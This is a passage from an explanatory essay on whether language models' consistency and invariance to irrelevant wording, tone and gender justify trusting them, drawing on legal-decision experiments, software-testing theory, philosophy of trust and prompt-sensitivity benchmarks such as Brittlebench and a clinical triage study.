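In one follow-up, the researchers had another model write more persuasive stories. The approval rate rose by only 0.6 points, but the reported flip rate was 43%. If that figure is correct, nearly half of the decisions changed but the changes almost cancelled out, which would be a serious failure of invariance. A mistake in matching the pairs is perhaps more likely, because two unrelated decisions that each have a 34% chance of approval would differ about 45% of the time. Until someone explains the figure, this follow-up adds little support to the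 main result.

### How the models compare with people

The claim that models are about a hundred times less susceptible than people rests on an indirect comparison, because no human decided these nine cases. The human figures come from reviews of earlier experiments, many of them on *framing*, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. A loan officer with a firm threshold of 680 might also reject an applicant at 672 every time, however sad the story.

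Chun and Elkins consider the closest human comparison to be a review of 48 studies in which jurors heard evidence and were then told to disregard it. The effect in that review was between 0.30 and 0.45. But evidence that a court excludes, such as an improperly obtained confession, can still be a good reason to think someone guilty. The hardship stories were designed to contain nothing relevant to the decision, so they should be easier to ignore. The researchers also did not have people rate how moving the stories were. Chun and Elkins acknowledge most of these limits and call a human study on the same cases the most important next step.

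Other researchers have directly compared models with people by giving the models materials from earlier human experiments. Sun, Zappala and colleagues used a mock-jury experiment in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, and Posner and Saran used an experiment on 31 US federal judges.

### Sympathy for the defendant

The experiment varied whether the defendant in the war-crimes appeal was remorseful or contemptuous of the tribunal, and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. By the legal standard, precedent should affect the outcome and the defendant's attitude should not, so the experiment tests both responsiveness to a relevant detail and insensitivity to an irrelevant one. GPT-4o passed both tests, because precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern, but the judges who had decided the appeal were influenced more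 by sympathy than by precedent.

*Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up with GPT-5, used a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, the human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Any departure from the law counts as an error, so a judge who used the discretion that some legal tests intentionally allow could be counted as having made one.

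Posner treats this perfect record as a possible weakness. He pointed out in the lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary of their study that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, takes the argument further. They argue that because experienced judges often depart from strict rules, such departures are an essential part of judging and not a flaw. They also doubt that there are many cases in which people should want the rules strictly applied.

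The argument from experience is weak, because experienced people can share a bias. Judges see thousands of defendants and may learn when a rule produces an injustice, but they may also get used to favouring people who seem decent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since it shows only that a defendant's attitude influenced judges on a legal question where it was irrelevant. The comparison with students is also weak evidence, since students may be unfit to be judges for reasons unrelated to how they treated this defendant. And sympathy may not regularly sway judges, since it didn't in *Silicon Formalism*.

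Posner and Saran's attempts to change GPT-4o's behaviour give a stronger reason for concern. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another attempt, explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant. That was correct in this appeal, but remorse can legally count at sentencing, and a model that dismissed it there would be ignoring a relevant detail. Chun and Elkins similarly warn that indifference to emotional content could do harm in asylum claims, disability accommodations and end-of-life care.

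A model should therefore ignore sympathy when the law makes it irrelevant and consider it when the law calls for it. To test whether a model can tell these situations apart, a tester could give it the same remorseful defendant twice, once in an appeal on a point of law and once at sentencing, and check that remorse affects only the sentence. The experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5 didn't include this comparison. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might respond better to an instruction to consider sympathy.

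### The order of the arguments

A model that ignores a defendant's character may still react to something even less relevant, such as the order in which the two sides are presented. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide 15 hard appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in each of which at least one of the real judges had dissented. Other language models, chosen to vary in skill, wrote arguments for each side. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the outcome changed in 11.2% to 57.8% of trials, depending on the model. Eight models showed *positional bias*, a tendency to favour a side because of where its case appears in the prompt.

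Some of these changes may be noise, since models often change their answers to split-decision cases even when the prompt stays the same. But noise can't easily explain the highest rate, 57.8%. If a model favours one party with probability $p$ on every run, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. The higher rate suggests that at least one model was reacting to the order itself. Earlier research that Wills describes found that the order of evidence can influence human judges too.

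Changes to the arguments are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant than changes to their order. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge must be open to persuasion, since a party has no fair hearing if nothing it says can change the result. But a judge shouldn't simply side with the better advocate. If a more skilful advocate rewrites one side's case and the model changes its decision, the change is proper if it was caused by a better argument but not if it was caused by better prose. A tester therefore has to separate legal content from style before scoring the change. Reversing the order avoids this difficulty because both sides' arguments stay the same.

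These results don't contradict those of Chun and Elkins, because the cases were so different. The rule gives a clear answer for a credit score of 672, even though it is close to 680. In a case that divided real appeal judges, a model may weigh the two sides almost equally, and then the order of the arguments can change the decision. A test made up only of clear cases will therefore tend to overstate how invariant a model is on hard ones. A tester also can't infer that a model unaffected by emotion will be unaffected by order. Chun and Elkins didn't test whether putting the story before or after the facts made a difference.

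A court or arbitration service that used such a model could run every case in both orders and send it to a human when the answers differed. About one in nine of these hard cases would go to a human with the steadiest model in the study, and more than half with the least steady. Posner would want a person to decide close calls in any case. He said in his lecture that if the outcome comes down to a coin toss, a human should do the tossing, so that other people can dispute the result.

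## The argument from consistency and invariance to justified trust

Suppose a hospital tests a triage assistant and finds that it is consistent, ignores typos and anxious tones, and gives more urgent advice when a symptom gets worse. The next patient will still send a message that nobody has tested. Getting from the test results to trust in the answer to that message takes an argument with five premises:

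1. A user's trust is warranted only if they have grounds for anticipating how the system will behave on cases not yet seen.
2. Testers can try only a few of the possible inputs.
3. If the outcome depends neither on the run nor on irrelevant details, a test of one input is evidence about every other input that describes the same case.
4. The tested cases cover the intended use.
5. The system behaved well on them.

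If all five hold and the system is consistent and invariant, the user has grounds for trusting it with a message that nobody has tested.

Suppose patients bring 300 different cases to the assistant and can word each one in 1,000 ways, which makes 300,000 possible messages. The hospital tries one wording of each case, and physicians find all 300 answers right. If the assistant is consistent and invariant, it is right on all 300,000 messages, because every wording of a case has the same right answer and gets the same outcome. Without those properties, the hospital has direct evidence about only the 300 messages it tested.

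The argument still works when invariance is imperfect. If the outcome for the tested wording is right, a different outcome for any other wording is wrong, so the error rate among the other wordings equals their flip rate. At a flip rate of 2%, the assistant would be wrong on about 6,000 of the 300,000 messages.

The hospital saves expert time because physicians have to judge only 300 answers. Software can compare the outcomes for the other 299,700 messages, and nobody has to determine which of those outcomes are right.

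### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 follows closely from the definition of warranted trust, since trust that depends on a system's ability needs some evidence of that ability. If a system is inconsistent, "cases not yet seen" also includes messages it has already answered correctly, because it may answer them differently next time.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. A message with 20 places where the writer can choose between two phrasings has more than a million versions, so 1,000 wordings per case is a low estimate.

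Software engineers debated premise 3 long before language models existed. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) examines the method of dividing a program's possible inputs into classes and testing one or a few from each. The method works perfectly only if every class is *homogeneous*, meaning that the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. One of the paper's examples is a program that reads three side lengths and names the type of triangle. A correct answer for one equilateral triangle doesn't show that the program will recognise the next one.

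Hamlet and Taylor prove that if a tester grouped inputs by both the answer they should get and the answer they do get, one successful test per group would establish that the program is correct. But a tester who could form those groups would already know what the program does with every input, and would not need to test it.

Invariance supplies part of this missing knowledge. Messages that differ only in details listed as irrelevant should get the same answer. An invariant system does give them the same answer, so testing one of them shows whether the answer is right for all of them. Premise 3 is therefore sound, but relying on it requires showing that the system is invariant.

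It also requires someone to draw the classes correctly, which is harder for text than for images. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) assumes that images with different right answers always differ by some minimum amount, so any image close enough to a labelled one shares its label. Messages have no such minimum distance. Misspelling four words of the angina message left the right advice unchanged, but replacing "on stairs" with "at rest" changed it. Testers therefore have to group messages by meaning, and if they put two different cases in one class, a test of one will mislead them about the other.

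Premise 4 fails if patients bring a case outside the 300 tested, or if the assistant behaves differently late in a long conversation than in the new conversations testers usually use.

Premise 5 rules out systems that are consistently wrong, such as the classifier in the same 2021 work that outputs "dog" for every image. Checking a few answers for correctness exposes this fault at once. But invariance also makes each check more important. If the physicians mislabel one case and the assistant agrees with them, the hospital will have approved 1,000 wrong answers based on one test.

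### Why not simply sample real use?

The most serious objection to premise 3 is that testers don't need it. A pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample without assuming that neighbours vote alike. Similarly, a hospital can estimate a system's error rate without relying on invariance or listing irrelevant details. If it draws 300 messages at random from those patients actually send, and the system answers every one correctly, it can be 95% confident that the error rate in use is below about 1%.

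Hamlet and Taylor argue that only tests that mimic typical use can give confidence in a program's daily performance, and that passing a few partition tests, however clever, adds nothing to that confidence. They build on an earlier comparison that found partition testing and random testing almost equally valuable, even under assumptions that seemed to favour partition testing.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tradition to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a set number of future tasks without failure under a given *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. A model can be reliable in this sense without being invariant if the wordings it fails on are rare.

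The objection holds for average error rates. A hospital that only wants to know how many wrong answers to expect next month should take a random sample. Invariance helps when the way the system is used changes, or when someone needs assurance about a particular case.

The 2021 work on machine-learning components has a formula that shows what happens when use changes. Divide the possible inputs into $m$ classes, each with a single right answer. The probability of a wrong answer to the next input is

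$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i \, \lambda_i$$

where $\text{Op}_i$ is the share of inputs that fall into class $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate within that class.

If the system is consistent and invariant, every $\lambda_i$ is either 0 or 1, and one test per case shows which. Suppose an invariant assistant is wrong on three of 300 cases, and those three make up 0.5% of the messages at one hospital and 4% at another. The second hospital can calculate its 4% error rate from its own records and the first hospital's tests, without testing the assistant again.

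Now suppose a different assistant gets every case right except when the message contains a certain kind of misspelling, which occurs in 0.5% of messages at the first hospital and 20% at the second. The first hospital's random sample may well contain no errors, and its estimate of under 1% would be correct there. The error rate at the second hospital is 20%, which no one could have predicted from the first hospital's results. Within each case, $\lambda_i$ depends on how people write, so it changes when different people write the messages.

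A low average error rate can also be a poor guide to an individual patient's risk. An error rate of 1% might mean that everyone runs a small risk, or that one person in a hundred gets wrong advice every time because of how they write. Testing a random sample of 300 messages can't distinguish these cases. It is also likely to miss rare emergencies. If one message in 10,000 describes a particular emergency, the sample has a 97% chance of containing no example of it. Hamlet and Taylor accept this point, and consider partition testing the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures before they happen.

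Even a low error rate can cause frequent failures in a busy service. If a clinic's assistant answers 100 messages a day and has an independent 1% chance of being wrong on each, it will give at least one wrong answer on about 63% of days.

A careful hospital would use both methods. It would test each known case, including the rare dangerous ones, and check that irrelevant details don't change the outcome. It would then sample real messages at random to estimate how often patients bring cases that are not on its list.

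### Untested edits and very capable models

Testers can show invariance only for the edits they try. A model whose output stayed the same across 1,000 wordings may give a different output for the next one, and a test of typos provides little evidence about dialect. Hamlet and Taylor point out that after a failure in the field, someone can always blame how the tester defined the class, since some narrower class would have separated the failure from the successes. This is another reason for the contract to name in advance the details that do not affect the system's output.

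The messages people really send are a better source of test wordings, but using them brings sampling back into the argument. Unless someone proves that a system is invariant, the evidence for premise 3 is itself a sample of wordings and supports only the claim that flips are rare. Sampling wordings is still cheaper than sampling right and wrong answers, because outcomes can be compared without an expert to label them.

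Another objection is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues reply in an appendix that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, where a classifier would also be perfectly fair because no group would have a higher error rate than another. They expect models to fall short of perfect accuracy on benchmarks because researchers keep designing harder ones as models improve. They add that a model can score highly on a benchmark and still do much worse after a minor change to the input.

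The part of this answer that depends on current models' weaknesses will matter less as models improve, and greater capability could make consistency and invariance automatic. Users would still need evidence of both. Even if a model answered every possible message correctly, a perfect score on 300 messages would not give users a reason to believe so unless those messages were informative about the rest.

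### Treating like cases alike

Both properties are also desirable for a moral reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. People in the same position have a claim to the same treatment, a principle philosophers usually trace to Aristotle. If an airline's agent grants one customer a refund and refuses another in the same circumstances, the second customer has grounds for complaint even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

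The principle of treating like cases alike has limits. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies it, and so does an assistant that gives every patient with a certain illness the wrong advice. If an assistant helps a random half of those patients, making it fail all of them would make their treatment more equal but help nobody. Equal treatment is therefore one consideration among several, and it can't justify a lower standard of care.

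Whether a random decision is fair also depends on what the system is distributing. A school with more equally qualified applicants than places can fairly draw lots, which gives people in the same position the same chance but not the same result. An agent that decides refunds at random also gives every customer the same chance, but this is unfair because refunds are not scarce in the way school places are. If the airline's policy entitles both customers to a refund, the airline has no reason to draw lots between them.

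The principle gives a hospital or lender a reason to insist on consistency and invariance, but it gives the user no evidence that the next answer is right, because a consistent system can give the same bad advice to every patient with the same symptoms.

### Is a good track record enough?

The five premises concern grounds that a user or tester could state. Reliabilists think a belief can be justified without such grounds. According to *process reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The person who holds the belief doesn't need to know how the process works.

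*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this to computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. It quotes Goldman's example of espresso machines, in which a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may be luck. Under the paper's theory, *computational reliabilism*, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable.

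They make one important change to Goldman's theory. Ordinary reliabilism requires that a process be reliable, but not that anyone have reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek expect researchers who rely on a method for checking simulations to be able to defend that method. (They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.) They name four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements of the real world.
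- **Robustness analysis:** a search for results on which several different models agree.
- **A history of successes and failures** with similar techniques.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider a rather weak source on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

Robustness in this sense means agreement between different models, not invariance. In their example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one predicted that it would affect 5% to 10% more of the population. Comparing the simulations is more like asking several chatbots the same question than rewording it for one.

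Invariance still fits reliabilism well. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet occurred. A track record covers only past cases, but evidence that the outcome doesn't depend on wording helps to show that a good record will extend to new messages.

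Invariance also helps with reliabilism's *generality problem*. Any belief results from many processes at once, and reliabilism doesn't settle which one's reliability determines whether the belief is justified. When a patient believes what a triage assistant says, the process may be described as using "an AI chatbot", "this chatbot for chest pain" or "this chatbot for a misspelt message about chest pain", and the reliability of each may differ. If the assistant is invariant to spelling, the last two are equally reliable and the patient doesn't have to choose between them.

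Some people want reasons as well as a track record before trusting an AI system. Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify ID photos of faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of them showing people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that the original result was not an accident of training.

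Durán argues that this could not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted knowledge about them. Inspecting its inner workings wouldn't help, since that would show only which facial features produced the label. Durán therefore wants evidence of the algorithm's technical performance, its links to established science, and its acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and replication.

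The example is only a limited objection to relying on track records. A high score on one collection of photos is a poor track record for the same reasons as a pneumonia model's score at its home hospital, and Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold on larger and more varied data. Scientific knowledge matters here mainly because it helps people predict when a model will stop performing as well as it has so far, and a strict reliabilist can accept that use of it.

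The limits of a record are clearer when a doctor and an AI system disagree about a patient. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) examines the rule that the doctor should defer to whichever of them is more reliable, and concludes that computational reliabilism cannot currently settle such disagreements. One difficulty is that a system can be better on average but worse for patients like this one. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) instead proposes that when a doctor and a system perform better together than either does alone, this should count as one indicator that their joint answers are reliable.

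Whether a record of reliability is enough also depends on what the user needs. A patient who wants to know whether to call an ambulance mainly needs the answer to be right. A refused loan applicant may also need a reason, which evidence of reliability can't provide. Without one, they can't correct an error in their file or argue that the lender applied the wrong rule.

### Relying on a system without trusting it

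Many philosophers would object that the argument, even if it succeeds, justifies only reliance. Katherine Hawley described trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) quotes this as a widely accepted view. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, and *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets out several proposals. Annette Baier holds that trusting people means relying on their good will towards you, "as distinct from their dependable habits". Karen Jones adds that you expect them to be moved to act by the thought that you are counting on them. Russell Hardin holds that you must believe your interests are part of theirs.

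Consistency and invariance are dependable habits in Baier's sense. If Baier is right, no test of either property could justify trust in an AI system, because the system has no good will to detect.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an example from the philosopher Mark Ryan which suggests that motives matter to trust. A sexist employer treats female employees well, but only for fear of social sanction. The employees can predict this treatment and rely on it, yet it would be odd to say they trust their employer. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but not trust it.

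One reply is to define trustworthiness without reference to motives. *Honesty and Its Limits* describes an account by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp on which being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that artefacts have obligations of a kind, because their functions come with norms. A triage assistant designed to recommend the right level of urgency would be trustworthy if it were disposed to do so. This account is close to the idea of a contract and makes consistency and invariance directly relevant.

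*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" in a broad sense that includes AI, partly because people ordinarily use the word this way. It still concedes to critics of this usage that talk of trustworthy AI may encourage people to think of software as human. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) raises the same concern.

The choice of word usually makes little difference, because someone who relies on a system in an emergency needs the same evidence either way. It matters more when something goes wrong. A patient who gets bad advice from an assistant can be disappointed in it but can hardly accuse it of betrayal, though they could accuse a developer that knew about the failures and hid them. Developers and hospitals have motives and can make commitments, so patients can trust them in Baier's full sense, for example to repeat the tests after each update.

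### What ordinary users can infer, and what they go by

Most users run no tests. Their own experience is a useful sample because it comes from the questions they themselves ask, but it is small. After 20 right answers in a row, a user still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an error rate of about one in seven. In medicine and law, users often never learn whether an answer was right. Good advice about coughs and rashes is also weak evidence of how the system would handle chest pain.

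Personal experience can therefore justify relying on a system for frequent, low-stakes questions whose answers the user can check, but it does very little to justify relying on the system in an emergency, even after years of satisfied use.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a single answer by a language model. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such examples on subjects from mathematics to law. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

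When people did generalise, they were sometimes badly mistaken. In one example, Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps. Respondents who saw this became more confident that the model would correctly answer an almost identically worded question, but it got that question wrong. In effect, they assumed premise 3, that success on one question carries over to similar ones, without evidence that the model was invariant.

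Vafa and colleagues also measured how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4 did best when right and wrong answers counted equally, scoring 0.569 out of 1. It did worst for cautious users, who would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure of the answer. There it scored 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored 0.392. The researchers conclude that a capable model can give people false confidence after a short interaction, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

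That second result calls for caution because the differences between models at the 99% level are small and the expectations came from a program trained to imitate the survey answers. The models are also several generations old, and people may have learned more about what chatbots can do since then. But Vafa and colleagues also prove, without relying on these figures, that a model can answer every question a weaker one can, plus others, and still perform worse in use. Suppose a model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees it succeed at arithmetic and advanced calculus will probably use it for basic calculus too, whereas they would never have tried that with a model that can only do arithmetic.

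There is less evidence about other cues, such as the polished interface that raised doctors' confidence in a tool. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) lists a provider's reputation and the user's experience with similar systems as influences on trust. Its prototype chatbot estimated users' trust from their self-reports and how often they accepted its answers, in only 15 sessions, so the results don't show how much either cue affects trust.

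Counting accepted answers is also an ambiguous measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and notes that a person who accepts a system's advice may already have agreed with it.

Expert testimony can give a user much better grounds than any of these cues, because it lets them benefit from tests they couldn't run or understand. But the testimony has to depend on the system's ability, so the expert must have been in a position to notice if the assistant had failed, and willing to report it. A company's advertisement usually fails this condition, since the company would probably praise the product either way. A report from an independent hospital may meet it, provided the hospital tested the version now in use.

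The expert should also state the contract. A patient with chest pain learns little from "This assistant is very good." It would be more useful to report that the assistant recommended the right urgency for adults with chest pain in nearly all tested cases, and that spelling and tone rarely changed its advice. The patient can then see whether the report covers their own message, even without knowing how the hospital ran the tests.

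## How strongly current language models react to wording, tone and gender

An expert's report on an assistant helps a patient only if its findings hold for the way that patient writes. Researchers have often found that a model's performance depends heavily on wording. In one early test that Sadrieh cites, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 percentage points lower with the worst wording of a prompt than with the best. Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the scoring methods.

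### Model or scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to two common ways of scoring answers automatically. In one, software searches the model's text for an answer in a fixed format, so it rejects correct answers that are phrased unexpectedly. In the other, the software counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write one. That option may not be what the model would have written.

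The team tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but left the questions alone. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for this second method. Twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the figure is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

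Scoring by meaning also made comparisons between models more stable, raising the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

A model's average score can stay stable while its answers to single questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. This share was 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 14% on the school science questions. The model tested on the school science questions was Gemma-2, whose average had barely moved, so its gains on some questions must have nearly cancelled its losses on others.

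Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that templates have little effect, which is reasonable when comparing models' average scores. The 27% of questions where correctness changed matter more to a patient who asks one question in one way. But that figure overstates the patient's risk, because testing each question with 12 templates gives it many chances to change. Correctness would differ between two randomly chosen templates on at most about 15% of questions, and some of those differences may also be run-to-run variation.

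Lenient scoring can't explain the results of Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, because their software only had to count words. They asked models for short answers of an exact length and varied how they stated the requirement. Nine models took part in this comparison:

| Instruction, where N is the required number of words | Answers of the right length |
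|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

People who read the instructions broadly agreed that they meant the same thing. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because two separate rounds with the first wording, on a slightly larger group of models, gave 49.5% and 49.2%. Another version, "Use no word count except N", moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first to fifth among 11 models and reversed the order of 24% of the pairs that had not tied.

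Few people would write "Use no word count except eight", and the task was hard for the models in every wording. More natural rewording can have much less effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes situations such as rain falling on an unframed watercolour and on a dog in a waterproof coat, and records how often models put the living subject first. The researchers reworded 262 of these prompts, and two graders checked that each new version was natural English and kept the meaning. The rewording made no statistically reliable difference to this rate in four models. This result is also about average rates, so individual answers may still have changed.

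### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that does register changes on single questions. Let $Y$ be 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, let $D$ be the question and let $P$ be the wording. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\left(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\right) + \mathbb{E}_D\left[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\right]$$

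The first part is large when some questions are much harder for the model than others, however they are worded. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. The *brittleness score* is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each, with these results:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Success rate | Variance across wordings |
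|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is right in half of the 16 cells, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance across wordings is 0.125, and the variance of the four success rates is also 0.125, so the brittleness score is 50%. But the model scores two out of four with every wording, so the standard deviation that Hua and colleagues use would be zero.

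Each cell in the table comes from a single run, as does each result in *Brittlebench*. A model that answered questions B and C at random, regardless of wording, could produce the same table. A tester could check for this by running each cell several times. If the answers within a cell varied, some of the apparent effect of wording would be run-to-run variation. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their figures for the effect of wording as an upper bound.

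*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared the effects of rerunning and rewording 15 prompts about H5N1 bird flu. GPT-5's answers had an average similarity of 0.932 when the prompt was identical and 0.962 when it was reworded, so rewording added no visible variation beyond what rerunning already produced. The two figures were almost equal for Gemini 3 Flash.

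The brittleness score is also a share, not an amount. A model could answer 99 out of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the last one correctly in half of its wordings. Its brittleness score would be about 50%, the same as in the table, although only one of its answers ever changes. So a patient would need to know the flip rate as well.

### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Some changed words, for example by adding typos or extra spaces. Others put quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question. A language model checked 2,400 of the riskiest edits and found only five that removed information needed for the answer.

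The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful edit of each kind:

| Model | Accuracy before edits | Changed words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 21%, matches the result for Llama 3.1-8B when the researchers put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. Some of that drop probably comes from the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, since the software read only answers that the models put inside a fixed tag. When the prompt also included worked examples, the same edit reduced Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy to under 11%, well below chance on questions with four or five options, so many of its responses probably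 had no readable answer in the tag.

A single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, and the comparison did not include Claude or GPT-5. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

The results for the two commercial models are better evidence that wording matters, though they need careful interpretation. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error, far more than most patients would make. The misspelt angina message had errors in about one word in six. GPT-5 also lost 3.7 points when the researchers only added spaces around punctuation, nearly as much as when they merged words. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and expect it would do better with more.

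Step-by-step reasoning makes models more accurate, but small edits to the text still lower their scores. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer mistakes overall when it reasoned step by step, but the average loss from three of the worst word-level edits fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in the older GPT-4o on 100 mathematics problems. Step-by-step reasoning raised its score on clean text from 0.42 to 0.90, but typos still reduced it to 0.70.

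Sometimes a model understands a garbled question but copies the errors into its answer. When Romanou and colleagues garbled the words in programming exercises, the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 37% to under 1%. The model had often copied the garbled words into its code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". Such copying would matter much less in medical advice, where a typo can leave the recommendation unchanged.

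### Tone and gender in clinical triage

Gourabathina and colleagues tested whether models change their triage advice when only the tone of a message or the gender of the patient changes. Their 1,954 cases came from Reddit posts, messages by cancer patients, and case descriptions written for medical tests and training. Edited versions of these cases brought the total to 6,232 scenarios. Five models and ten physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The physicians reviewed a subset of the scenarios and made 7,356 annotations.

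GPT-4o wrote the edits. It swapped or removed the patient's gender, and in messages written by patients it also made the tone more "colourful" or more uncertain. The changes were mild. For example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". Uncertain versions added phrases such as "I think" and "maybe".

The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The team ran each model three times per scenario and took the majority answer, which reduces the effect of variation between runs.

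| | Accuracy on original cases | Change under colourful tone, Reddit posts only | Average change over four edits, where the physicians' majority stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −5.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −14.4 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −5.3 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −12.0 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −5.3 | −1.3 |

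GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the physicians on the original cases, but its score fell about twice as much as theirs when the tone became colourful. The Llama model's score fell about as much as the physicians' did.

Even the physicians' five-point drop may be partly an artefact. Each physician who read the original cases was one of the three whose votes set the correct answer, which raised their score. Different physicians read the edited version without this advantage, so the physicians' average accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if tone had no effect.

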